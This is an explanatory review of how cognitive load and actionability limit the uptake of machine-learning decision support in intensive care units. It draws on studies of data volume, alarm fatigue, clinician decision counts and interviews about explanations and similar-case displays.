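# Cognitive load and actionability as design constraints for clinical AI in intensive care units

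## Intensive care, decision support and the limits of attention

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients who need continuous monitoring or organ support, such as a ventilator to breathe for them or a machine to do the work of their kidneys. Neonatal (NICU) and paediatric (PICU) units treat newborns and children. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, predictions or advice for a decision. Much of the research on it in intensive care now uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from the records of past patients. The clinicians who would use this software already have more data than they can attend to. Even an accurate new tool takes up some of their attention, so its designers have to consider what it offers in return.

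Intensive care specialists (intensivists) usually lead the unit, with doctors in training under them. Nurses stay at the bedside, often with one or two patients each, while pharmacists, physiotherapists and, in some countries, respiratory therapists see patients throughout the unit. At least once a day, the team goes from bed to bed on a ward round, hears how each patient has done since the last visit and agrees on a plan for the hours ahead. Beds are scarce because they are expensive to set up and run (*An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, 2025), so the team also has to judge who can safely leave.

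Bedside monitors record heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, often every second. Ventilators report their settings and the pressure and volume of each breath. Laboratory results arrive in batches, with blood gases available within minutes and blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood) after a day or more. Notes record what sensors don't detect, such as a nurse's observation that a patient's skin looks mottled. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covers 97 machine-learning studies from ICUs, all from before November 2020. Of these, 59 used laboratory values, 55 used vital signs and 43 used ventilation parameters. One study of clinical events used 87 variables, more than any clinician weighs per patient on a round.

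### What the software offers

Developers build most of these models by collecting past cases with known outcomes and fitting a function that maps each case's data to its outcome. For a new patient, the function produces a prediction, usually a probability, such as the probability that the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. Alerting software interrupts someone when the probability passes a set threshold. Some systems also suggest a treatment. Of the 97 studies that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 46 predicted outcomes such as death, 32 tried to identify a coming event such as sepsis or kidney injury, 13 dealt with monitoring and diagnosis, and 6 dealt with treatment decisions.

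An alert's threshold determines how much attention it takes up. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, describe two sepsis models. One had a sensitivity of 26% (the share of septic patients it caught) and a specificity of 98% (the share of other patients it rightly left alone). The other had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 64%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom develop sepsis, the first model would catch 26 cases and raise 18 false alarms, while the second would catch 90 and raise 324. Staff using the second model can be expected to develop alert fatigue, which means they respond less to alerts after receiving many that need no action.

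Evidence for treatment suggestions is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues cite a system that recommends either high-flow oxygen through the nose or non-invasive ventilation, usually delivered through a mask. In 1,261 ICU encounters, patients whose actual treatment matched the recommendation needed invasive ventilation less often and had a lower risk of death. But doctors may have departed from the recommendation most often in the patients who were hardest to treat, which would produce the same pattern even if the advice had no benefit.

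### How much of it is in use

Very little of the published research has reached the bedside. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, graded 1,263 studies of AI for adult ICUs on a nine-level technical readiness scale that originated at NASA. Their search ran from July 2020 to June 2024. They placed 936 studies (74%) at the prototype stage or below. Another 302 (24%) had tested a model on data from outside the setting where it was developed. Only 25 (2%) had put a model into a clinical environment, and 5 of those hid the output from staff. None had reached the top level, integration into clinical practice. Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, found no evidence in 34 systematic reviews that AI decision support was embedded in routine ICU care.

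The 2% is a share of studies, and hospitals may use more models than the literature covers. Berkhout and colleagues excluded models whose scope extended beyond the ICU, such as hospital-wide deterioration alerts, and they could not count products that hospitals bought without publishing anything about them. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (2026), AI tools are increasingly built into the electronic health records of high-income hospitals as dashboards and automated alerts.

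*Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (2026), an international survey of about 510 professionals, found that 36.8% regularly encountered AI in their daily work. When asked which kinds they had ever encountered, 68.2% named closed-loop ventilation, in which the ventilator adjusts its own settings, and 13.3% named decision support systems. The most familiar kind of ICU AI therefore works without requiring anyone to read a prediction. This may simply reflect what manufacturers build into ventilators, but it is also what one would expect if attention were the scarce resource.

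### Working memory and cognitive load

Working memory holds information while people use it. It can hold only a few items at a time and loses them within seconds unless the person rehearses them. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory. Too much of it slows thinking, creates blind spots in attention and leads to more errors, according to Gandhi, Classen and colleagues (2023) in *How can artificial intelligence decrease cognitive and work burden*. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s onwards, divides the load into intrinsic, extraneous and germane parts.

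Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task. Drudi, Matta and colleagues give a good ICU example in *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. A doctor who considers raising the dose of a vasopressor (a drug that tightens the blood vessels to lift blood pressure) must predict how the change will interact with a stiff heart muscle and with continuous dialysis, over days as well as hours. Better software might help with the forecast, but a tidier screen will not remove these interactions because they occur in the patient.

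Extraneous load comes from how information is presented. If the vasopressor dose is on one screen, the blood results on another and the fluid balance in the nursing chart, a doctor has to remember the numbers as she moves between them, and that effort contributes nothing to the decision.

Germane load usually means the effort of learning. For example, a trainee works out why a patient's blood pressure drops whenever the dialysis machine removes fluid quickly, and recognises the pattern at once the next time. Gandhi and colleagues use the term somewhat differently, for the part of the load that shrinks as a person becomes more skilled. Under either definition, experience matters, and a display that is easy for a senior intensivist to use can be demanding for a doctor in her first month on the unit.

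Decision support most directly affects extraneous load. Software that gathers scattered values in one place lowers this load, while a risk score on a separate page raises it because someone has to open the page. When a score contradicts the clinician's own judgement, the clinician also has to work out which is wrong.

A common instrument for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The ratings run from 0 to 100. Because the performance scale runs from perfect to failure, a high number means a heavier workload on all six. In the original procedure the person then goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed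 more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight *w*. With *r* for the rating, the overall score is

(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Many researchers drop the weights and average the six ratings, a version known as the raw TLX.

NASA-TLX scores are self-reports about a whole task, so they cannot separate the load of a complicated patient from the load of a bad screen unless researchers hold the patient constant and change only the screen. The questionnaire also takes up time that clinicians are short of, so Gandhi and colleagues prefer unobtrusive measures where possible, such as logs of the time clinicians spend in the electronic record. These logs show how clinicians spend their time in the record, but not how hard they are thinking.

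### Actionability, explanation and contestability

Actionability is the degree to which an output can change what a clinician does, in time for it to matter. It is separate from accuracy, since a correct sepsis warning may change nothing if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. It also depends on the decision being made. A prediction of a patient's risk of death does not indicate which drug to give, but *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* argues that a low predicted risk can support a decision to discharge the patient, which frees a bed.

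Berkhout and colleagues report that predicting death was an aim of 33% of the studies that had not gone beyond testing on outside data. At that rate, about 8 of the 25 studies that reached a clinical environment would have shared this aim, but none did. Poor actionability could explain the gap, but so could convenience, because 13 of the 25 dealt with images or video, where a model can fit into a task that staff already do.

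An explanation is information given with a model's output to show why the model produced it. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish explanations by features, which show how much each input counted towards the prediction, from explanations by example, which point to similar cases. They argue that users want an "actionable understanding", meaning enough understanding for whatever they are trying to do. A list of features can fail to provide this. Drudi and colleagues note that it may mark heart rate as important for a sepsis prediction without showing whether the model has wrongly treated a fast heart rate caused by fluid loss as a sign of infection.

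A system is contestable if it lets its user find grounds to reject a particular output. This definition follows Güzey, Uçar and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by computer engineers and neonatologists at Trakya University in Turkey. They treat explanation as a means to contestability, and recount the case of a model that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because their hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A doctor can't see this from a risk score alone. An explanation showing that asthma lowered the patient's score gives her a reason to reject it, if she has time to read the explanation and knows enough medicine to find it odd.

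### The central claim and two responses to it

Güzey and colleagues write that ICU clinicians face massive amounts of information and will accept a new system only if it is "worthy of its cognitive load in novelty and actionability". Novelty here means telling clinicians something they did not already know. An alert that a patient with collapsing blood pressure is unstable has almost no novelty, since the nurse is already at the bedside.

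Güzey and colleagues drew on *Tell me something interesting* (2022) for this claim, a mixed-methods study by Eini-Porat, Amir and colleagues of what clinicians need and expect from ICU prediction models. They also cited Liao and Varshney to support the view that a system should reduce the amount of information and make it easier to take in. This goes a little beyond the source, since Liao and Varshney were writing about AI users in general and the extra load that explanations impose. Güzey and colleagues extended the point to whole systems in an ICU.

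They used the claim to justify a design choice and did not test it. The claim is also about acceptance, and clinicians could accept a tool that does nothing for patients. Cognitive load is only one possible reason why so few models reach the bedside. Drudi and colleagues cite biased training data, models that fail outside the hospital that built them, and unsettled legal liability, among other causes. A tool whose benefits far outweigh its cognitive load could still fail for any of these reasons, so the claim is best read as a necessary condition for uptake.

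Two designs are meant to work within clinicians' limited attention. The first reduces many patient features to a single interpretable number. ICUs have long used severity scores such as APACHE, which estimate the risk of death; Güzey and colleagues instead computed a distance between patients. The second, a similar-case view, plots past patients like the current one in two dimensions, along with their known outcomes. This design is more likely to overload clinicians' attention, because each past patient on the screen is one more thing to look at. Güzey and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had considered comparison with similar patients too demanding for ICUs.

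The evidence on the claim and both responses is presented below in order, from the need for a tool to its use. Measurements of information load and workload come first, because they can show how scarce attention is. Next are interviews about what clinicians say they would use, and formal analysis of when a prediction can change a decision at all. These are followed by a published design for preterm infants that applies both responses, and technical comparisons of how much a flat plot of patients preserves. Experiments with clinicians then test whether displays and advice alter judgement, usually on simulated or past cases. Last are hospital trials, which measure effects on care and on patients, and records of daily use, which show which tools clinicians still open after the researchers leave.

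## Measurements of information load in the ICU

The most often repeated count of ICU data, a median of 1,348 items per patient per day, comes from a children's unit in Toronto. *Quantifying the volume of documented clinical information in critical illness* (Manor-Shulman, Beyene et al., 2008) used the unit's computer records from 2000 to 2005 to count the items staff documented in each full day, midnight to midnight, for every child who stayed at least 24 hours. Across 41,202 patient-days, the middle half of the daily counts fell between 1,018 and 1,664. Counts were higher for children on more machines, up to 2,354 items a day for those on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The daily count also rose by 26% over the six years, and greater use of machines did not account for the rise.

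Most of these items are routine entries. *Volume of Clinical Information Generated in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009), a commentary on the Toronto study, reports that 34% concerned fluid balance, 21% breathing and ventilation, 17% vital signs and only 6% laboratory results. A heart rate charted every hour adds 24 items a day, so the number of distinct things to know about a child was well below 1,348. However, the count left out handwritten notes, medication orders, conversations and the continuous tracings on the monitors, so it understates the total amount of information.

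Units that responded to *A Survey of Rounding Practices in Canadian Adult Intensive Care Units* reported a median of 15 minutes per patient. At that pace, a team would have to take in about 90 items a minute to get through all 1,348, so clinicians must already be leaving most of the record unread on rounds.

The figure of more than 200 variables has a thinner basis. *Artificial Intelligence in the Intensive Care Unit* credits it to an essay by Alan Morris, an intensive care physician in Utah, who put the number of variables for a patient on a ventilator at 236. That is the number available to consider, and doctors may use far fewer. *Data utilization for medical decision making at the time of patient admission* (2013) found that admitting doctors never used more than a quarter of the clinical data in the record. *Dealing with information overload*, a review, adds that these doctors used about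 11 of 51 kinds of information for an average admission, most often heart rate, oxygen saturation, breathing and blood pressure. They may look at more on morning rounds, once they know a patient.

Newer counts measure other things. *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* (2018) found 633 to 689 manual chart entries per 12-hour ICU shift, or nearly one a minute. The range on ordinary acute wards was 631 to 875, so by this measure the burden was no higher in the ICU. *Health Care and Precision Medicine Research* (2019) measured the data that machines transmit. A bedside monitor could send up to 892 channels, including settings and device details. Based on three patients, it produced about 17 megabytes per adult patient per day.

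Machine data also explain why some published figures are much larger. *Standardized Comparison of Voice-Based Information and Documentation Systems to Established Systems* repeats a figure of more than 1,000 data points per hour, compared with 56 per hour in Toronto. One channel that sends a reading every five seconds yields 720 an hour, so two channels exceed 1,000. Both figures can be right, but only the Toronto one relates closely to what staff write down or read. None of the newer counts repeats the Toronto method, so they can't show whether that number has kept rising.

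### Decisions and alarms

*An observational study of decision making by medical intensivists* (McKenzie et al., 2015) followed the doctors leading morning rounds in a 24-bed academic medical ICU. In 920 bedside discussions, the doctors made 8,174 decisions, or 8.9 per patient and 102 per day, over rounds that lasted 3.7 hours on average. The identity of the intensivist explained more of the variation in decision counts than any other factor, so two doctors with the same patients would produce different counts.

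The newest count is far higher, with a median of 474 decisions per shift. In *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues (2026) shadowed five doctors in a German surgical ICU for 38 twelve-hour day shifts between October and December 2025. An observer who had worked as an ICU nurse logged each decision on a phone counter. Much of the gap from the earlier study's 102 decisions comes from the longer observation time, since the hourly rates are about 28 in the earlier study and 39 in the later one. The German team also counted very small decisions.

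Hieber and colleagues graded each decision on six criteria, including risk, complexity and time pressure. Almost 90% were small, such as stopping a stable medication. About 10% were medium, such as removing a breathing tube after a successful trial of breathing without support. Only 8 of the 17,953 decisions were large, such as starting ECMO in septic shock, and another 7 concerned the end of life. A tool built only for decisions on the scale of ECMO could have helped at most eight times in 456 hours. The grading scale was new and unvalidated, but small decisions were so common that a better scale would probably not change the overall pattern much.

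Neither count includes the work of running the unit. For *Managing daily intensive care activities*, Lundgrén-Laine, Kontio and colleagues (2011) asked the charge nurses and intensivists leading shifts in two Finnish ICUs to think aloud as they worked, and recorded more than 230 unplanned decisions a day.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) is the standard count of bedside alarms. The researchers stored every monitor alarm in five adult ICUs at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The monitors produced over 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even a true alarm may need no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast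 rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed care in an American children's hospital and found that 87% of clinical alarms in the PICU needed no action. Both alarm counts are more than ten years old, and an ICU with different monitors or alarm limits could have quite different numbers.

### Where a team's capacity runs out

None of these counts measures how much a team can handle. *Investigating the cognitive capacity constraints of an ICU care team* (Park, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) looked for that limit in the records of 6,240 admissions to a 32-bed medical ICU at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota between 2016 and 2018. The study treated the team as a single system that takes in patient data and produces decisions, and measured its output by medication orders. Total orders should rise steadily with the number of patients as long as the team keeps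 up, so if they start to rise more slowly, the team may have reached its capacity.

In a Poisson regression (a standard model for counts) fitted to hourly orders in separate segments, the slope changed at 18 patients. The ICU team wrote 0.74 orders per patient per hour up to that point and 0.65 above it, a fall of 12%. In hours when more than 60% of the patients needed invasive ventilation at some point in their stay, the slope changed earlier, at 16 patients, and orders fell by 22%, from 0.81 to 0.63. The point of change did not move when a large share of patients were at high risk of death or when there were several new arrivals.

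Park and colleagues acknowledge that orders are not the same as cognitive load, and there are reasons to doubt that the bend marks a mental limit. The median number of patients was also 18, so if the bend were a limit, the team would have been over it in close to half of all ordinary hours. The mix of patients also changed as the unit filled. New patients needed about three times as many orders per hour as the rest, and the unit took in fewer of them when beds were short, which would lower the average even if the team were fresh. The paper's breakdown partly fits this explanation. In hours with at most one new patient, orders per patient fell by only 6% past the bend, compared with 13% in hours with more. Orders per patient still fell past 18 patients, but the data cannot show whether this was because the team was tired or the patients were more settled, and the study did not look at whether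 anyone missed an order that a patient needed.

Held, Neumeier and Amass (2024), in *Extraneous Load, Patient Census, and Patient Acuity Correlate With Cognitive Load*, had 76 clinicians rate their own workload after 32 ICU rounds, using a questionnaire derived from the NASA-TLX. During the rounds, observers counted events that add extraneous load: distractions, repetitions, moments of split attention and departures from the usual way of presenting a patient. One occurred every 2 minutes 51 seconds. Each extra event per hour was associated with a workload score 2.4 points higher, each new patient with a score 5.2 points higher, and each severely ill patient with a score 3.4 points higher.

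On these figures, a new patient adds about as much load as two more disruptions an hour, so the avoidable part of the load is not trivial. But over 80% of the events were distractions or departures from format, most of which better software would not prevent. Software that sends alerts during the round could add to them.

### Reading the record before, during and after rounds

In *A time motion study of ICU workflow and the impact of strain*, observers followed 30 doctors in five ICUs for 137 hours. Reviewing data and documentation took up 38% of that time and direct patient care 17%, with some tasks overlapping.

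For *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?* (Zhang, Mosier and Subbian, 2025), one observer spent 35 hours in 2022 with nine care teams in two ICUs of an American hospital system as they decided how to support patients' breathing, for example with a mask or with a tube and ventilator. The teams used the electronic health record differently before, during and after the morning round.

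Before the round, residents and fellows (doctors in training) worked alone at computers to put together an account of each patient. Useful facts were hard to find in the repetitive notes. Ventilator settings appeared in three parts of the record, one more up to date than another, and not all of the residents knew this. The software could not show two sections side by side, so some doctors used a phone or tablet as a second screen and others printed the notes. They also walked to the bedside to check with nurses that the record was right. During one check, a doctor found a patient on a ventilator with no ventilator order in the system.

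During the round, most of the team worked from handwritten sheets, on which each resident had recorded the overnight events, the numbers and a plan. One or two people brought portable computers to show chest X-rays, look up missing values and enter simple orders. The doctors entered the more complicated orders after the round, often late because other patients were waiting. To order one kind of mask ventilation, they first had to complete a checklist, although the team had already decided to use it.

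The doctors had more data than they needed but no single place that showed the relevant items together, so they compiled the handwritten sheet every morning. The checklist was not actionable because it came too late to change the decision, yet it still took up attention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that decision support for this choice should appear before the round, while a resident is still working out what is wrong. They plan to build such a tool, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Both units also used the same record system, which may limit how widely the findings apply. The timing problem is likely to be more general, because many teams settle the day's plan on a morning round.

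### From data to overload to error

There is little direct evidence that large volumes of data overload clinicians, although the usual argument for decision support assumes that they do and that the overload leads to mistakes. None of the studies above changed the amount of data about a patient and measured the effect on workload. Hieber and colleagues came fairly close, but they counted decisions rather than data. An extra 0.5 decisions per five minutes, or 72 more over a shift, was associated with an end-of-shift fatigue score 2.1 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50. Yet the average doctor's score barely changed between morning and evening, and stable differences between the five doctors accounted for about 92% of the variation in evening scores.

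Their results on timing complicate the argument further. They divided each shift into five-minute intervals and measured how unevenly decisions fell across them with

*B* = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ),

where μ is the mean number of decisions per interval and σ is the standard deviation. *B* is −1 when every interval has the same number of decisions and approaches +1 when they come in a few dense bursts. Doctors reported better moods after shifts with more bursts, and the worst moods after shifts that were both quiet and even. There were only five such shifts, and the mood difference between them and busy shifts disappeared in a check that used ranks instead of raw scores. It is weak evidence that quiet shifts are bad for doctors. It does make it harder to assume that removing decisions, particularly interesting ones, will bring relief.

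The best evidence for the second step, from overload to error, concerns alarms and measures delays in responding to them. Bonafide and colleagues timed how long nurses took to respond when an alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. Nurses took longer when the patient had set off more needless alarms in the previous two hours. The study measured a change in behaviour in a real hospital, but overload may not be the cause, because nurses may sensibly choose to respond more slowly to a monitor that is usually wrong.

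Other studies measured errors without measuring load. *Has information technology finally been adopted in Flemish intensive care units?* cites a count by Donchin and colleagues, from the 1990s, of 1.7 errors per patient per ICU day. The same research produced the figure of 178 activities per patient per day that appears in *A computer-assisted recording, diagnosis and management of the medically ill system*. Together, the two figures give an error rate of about 1% per activity, which is low but still means an alarming number of errors for each patient. They don't show whether the errors happened when staff had the most to attend to.

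Studies of tired decision-makers also often fail to measure errors. In *Burden of decision making and cognitive function amongst high consequence decision-makers*, Khalil, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that ICU consultants reacted more slowly after 24 hours on call, but lost sleep alone could explain this, regardless of how many decisions they had made. Hieber and colleagues gave the doctors in their study test cases after each shift. The doctors were less certain of their answers after shifts with more interruptions, but the cases had no correct answers, so the test could measure only certainty. Hieber and colleagues also cite a systematic review in which 45% of quantitative studies of health professionals found a significant effect of decision fatigue and 55% did not, and another review in which only about a quarter of hospital studies judged decisions against a quality standard.

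Evidence conflicts on whether intensivist caseload is linked to mortality, which would be the most important outcome. According to a summary in The Hospitalist, Gershengorn and colleagues found that mortality fell as the number of patients per intensivist rose to 7.5, and increased beyond that. Tran reports that Kahn and colleagues tracked daily caseloads in the records of a Pittsburgh hospital system and found no link with mortality. Caseload is a crude proxy for information load, since having more patients also means less time at each bedside.

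Much of the literature asserts a link between the volume of data and cognitive load or error without measuring it. Manor-Shulman and colleagues call their 1,348 items a source of workload and an opportunity for error, but they measured neither. Davidson, Ferrer Portillo and colleagues (2022), in *Requirements for a Bespoke Intensive Care Unit Dashboard*, interviewed six staff in Bristol about a planned display and concluded that digital tools could reduce cognitive load and clinical errors. Patel and Buchman (2016), in *Cognitive Overload in the ICU*, make the link in a case commentary that emphasizes interruptions. *Standardized Comparison of Voice-Based Information and Documentation Systems to Established Systems* cites a 2011 paper by Ahmed and colleagues for the claim that more data brings more errors. That paper reports an experiment on two displays of the record, so it bears on how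 software presents data more than on how much data a patient generates.

The claim that cognitive overload causes 80% of user error seems to distort a different finding and does not belong in an argument about cognitive load. *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* (Gasciauskaite, Lunkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) attributes about 80% of treatment errors in intensive care and during operations to inadequate situation awareness, which means failing to notice what is happening, understand it or foresee what comes next. Schulz and colleagues (2016) found such failures in 81.5% of 200 reports from a German incident-reporting system for anaesthesia and intensive care. Staff choose which incidents to report, so the share may not hold for errors in general. More importantly, overload is only one cause of these failures. A doctor can miss a falling blood pressure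 because she has too much to look at, but also because she is inexperienced, out of the room or looking at a chart that nobody has updated.

The large volume of information in the ICU is well established, and it is a good reason to require evidence that a new tool is worth adding. It does not show whether a particular tool would reduce the load on its users. A doctor who uses 11 kinds of information for an admission and then receives a risk score has 12, unless the score lets her skip some of the others. Whether she skips them depends on how much she trusts the score and what she needs to decide, and counts of data points do not measure either.

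## Interviews: what ICU clinicians say they would use

Counts of data and alarms show that clinicians have little attention to spare, but not what they would find worth their attention. Several research groups have asked them, mostly in semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher brings a list of questions and follows up on unexpected answers. These interviews can bring out reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but most of the studies had between 7 and 15 participants, too few to show how common a view is.

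### Predictions that tell clinicians something

The claim about novelty and actionability comes from a 2022 study by Eini-Porat and colleagues. The study found that the models ICU clinicians wanted differed from what most developers were building in what they should predict, how far ahead they should look, and how to judge whether they deserve trust. The time horizons clinicians preferred depended on what they could act on.

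Besides answering questions, the clinicians marked up recordings of vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and ranked their interest in predictions over different intervals and in different contexts. Three members of the team, Eini-Porat, Eytan and Shalit, later turned these rankings into formulas for scoring a prediction model in *Aiming for Relevance* (2024). They used half-hour steps to match the time scale that clinicians had asked for.

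Clinicians' interest in a prediction rose as the vital sign left its normal range, then levelled off at extreme values, because such patients already have the staff's attention. Interest also rose quickly as a trend became steeper. The 2022 study did not measure a curve for sudden departures from a trend, but clinicians often mentioned them. Such a change may signal a new problem, and staff are less likely to have expected it.

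Correct predictions that nothing will change had little value to them. Most ICU patients are stable most of the time, so a "model" that always predicts the last reading again can have a respectable average error. It would be right for 48 hours and then miss the deterioration in the final hour. To give more weight to surprises, Eini-Porat and colleagues proposed the cost

(*T*ₑ − *T*ₐ)² × |*y* − *ŷ*|,

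where *T*ₑ is the slope if the recent trend simply continues, *T*ₐ is the slope that actually occurs, *y* is the true reading and *ŷ* is the predicted one. Suppose a patient's blood pressure has been flat. If it stays flat, both slopes are zero and so is the cost, however good or bad the prediction was. If it starts to fall by 5 mmHg per step and the model misses the new reading by 10 mmHg, the cost is 25 × 10 = 250.

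The formula captures novelty well, but novelty is not enough. It gives no penalty when a model forecasts a collapse and the patient stays on course, so a developer who used it alone would not discourage false alarms. The team's other two measures, for abnormal values and for trends, penalise that mistake, and the team also kept the ordinary squared error in training. A straight line is also a crude stand-in for what a clinician expects. A doctor who has just given fluids expects the blood pressure to rise, so she learns nothing new from a prediction that it will, even though the rise breaks the trend.

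### Reasons and certainty

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians about explanations for model predictions. Six worked in the ICU and four in the emergency department at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Half were senior and half were in training, and most knew a fair amount about clinical machine learning. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked the ICU clinicians to imagine an alarm warning that a patient would have a cardiac arrest within minutes, when they had not suspected it.

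The clinicians wanted to know which patient features had most affected the prediction, so they could compare the model's reasoning with their own. A junior ICU clinician said it was possible to use "just a number", but it would carry less weight in a decision than a number whose meaning was clear. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was. From the interviews, Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an explanation should be short and lead to a next step, such as checking on the patient, ordering a test or starting a treatment. They warned against repeating what ICU staff already know. For example, a patient's age may strongly affect a model's prediction, but highlighting it is pointless if staff would do the same for a patient of any age.

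Clinicians in later studies from other countries also asked to see the model's certainty. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian ICUs. Six of the 14 wanted to see the level of certainty or the potential for bias. For *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026), Jung, Zerlik and colleagues worked with staff in Dresden on a tool that recommends ventilator settings. Future users had chosen five kinds of explanation from a list of 17, and they wanted two of them on the main screen: the model's certainty and a warning when a patient's values are highly unusual. They did not choose counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the output to change. Tonekaboni and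 colleagues had also judged these unsuitable for the ICU.

Some of the Toronto clinicians suggested that the software should report only results with very high certainty. This would reduce alerts, but doctors would get no result for the patients who are hardest for the software to assess, and they may want a second opinion most for those patients. The choice is much like the one between the two sepsis models described earlier.

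Rahman and colleagues also tested how clinicians respond to conflicting explanations. They showed each participant a prototype tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient's early warning score, a simple tally of abnormal vital signs, would trigger a call for help. The examples were two real patients whose deterioration the tool had correctly predicted. Two explanation methods each listed three main reasons for each prediction. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that later triggered the call at the top of its list, while the second omitted it. The disagreement bothered few of the clinicians. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and 12 saw the output as a reason to review the patient, along with everything else they knew.

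This is a sensible response to a correct warning, but every prediction in the exercise was correct, and a clinician at the bedside doesn't know in advance whether a prediction is correct. The interviews therefore show that clinicians may accept a correct prediction even when its explanation is poor. They do not show whether a good explanation would help clinicians reject an incorrect prediction, which is what contestability requires.

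Novelty can also conflict with trust. Twelve of the Australian participants indicated they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking, and all ten in Toronto tied continued use to whether predictions matched their expectations and the patient's condition. Yet a tool that always agrees with its user provides only reassurance. Giving familiar reasons for surprising predictions could partly resolve this conflict. One senior doctor in the Australian study said a plausible explanation would make them rethink. But a wrong prediction can also come with a plausible explanation, so this approach could make errors more persuasive.

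### The objection to similar-case views

Tonekaboni and colleagues asked the Toronto clinicians whether they would like to see examples of similar patients, what would make a case similar and how they would use such examples. The clinicians thought the examples could help with some tasks, such as finding a diagnosis, but did not find them appealing where time is short, such as in the ICU or the emergency department. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that in an ICU, when there is very little time to act, patient similarity is neither informative nor usable and results in "cognitive overload".

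The objection is partly about time, since a clinician who has minutes to prevent a cardiac arrest cannot study the records of five other children. The examples may also not change what the clinician does next, and Tonekaboni and colleagues give little weight to explanations that only help a user understand the model.

The remaining difficulty is defining "similar". Clinicians pointed out that patients with the same outcome can have very different courses of illness, and that similar courses can lead to different outcomes. Software that matches patients by outcome will therefore pick different cases from software that matches them by course of illness. Even with ample time, a doctor has to know which kind of match she is looking at before she can learn from it.

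The claim that a similar-case view would overload clinicians has the least support. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite a general work on human factors and adverse events for it, but they did not build such a view or measure anyone's workload. Their scenario, an impending cardiac arrest, was also close to the least favourable one possible for a similar-case view. Many ICU decisions take longer. A resident doctor interviewed in Bristol, for example, said that everyone wants to see a patient stable for at least 24 hours before discharge from the unit. The overload objection is convincing for alarms, but much less so for decisions that a team can prepare before the morning round. Güzey and colleagues respond to it with a plot meant to make the comparison quick.

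Some of the Toronto clinicians did want to see similar patients, because they were curious about what staff had done in those cases and how it had turned out. They were asking for evidence about treatment, which has little to do with explaining a model. Software can provide part of that evidence without showing individual patients. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), researchers observed six critical care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed clinicians afterwards about how they manage sepsis. One of the paper's displays summarises how often clinicians gave fluids or vasopressors in similar cases, and notes whether they mostly did the same thing. It leaves out the outcomes, which the Toronto clinicians also wanted, but those would be hard to interpret because sicker patients tend to get more treatment.

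Evidence from outside intensive care suggests that lack of time is not the only problem. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, ten participants tried a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return. Seven said they were confused or misled when it showed other patients beside the risk score as an explanation, and only three understood the approach. Two recalled that the score had been clear on its own. However, the system showed "influential examples", meaning past patients who had a large effect on the model's prediction. These patients need not resemble the current one, so clinicians who expect similar patients have good reason to be confused. The result is evidence against showing unexplained examples next to a score, but it is weaker evidence against showing patients chosen for their similarity and making clear what that similarity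 is based on.

### Whether one number is enough

Clinicians disagree about single scores partly because they have different tasks in mind. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, showed prototype displays of an early warning score to 15 physicians and nurses in hour-long interviews. The clinicians found the score most useful for triage, when they scan a list of patients to decide who needs attention first. Even for triage, they wanted to know whether the score was rising or falling. One physician said that a high score would probably not draw attention if it was falling, because patients who were getting worse came first.

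The score was less useful once a clinician was treating a particular patient. A physician who had given fluids for low blood pressure would check the blood pressure 15 and 30 minutes later and look at the patient's colour. The physician said the score could not replace these checks because it was "just one number", and asked how it could account for the treatment the patient had received. A nurse noted that long-standing illness can inflate a score, so a rapid response team would still have to look into the patient's background. Another physician recalled a doctor who discharged a patient with an oxygen reading of 100%, not knowing that the patient was on supplemental oxygen.

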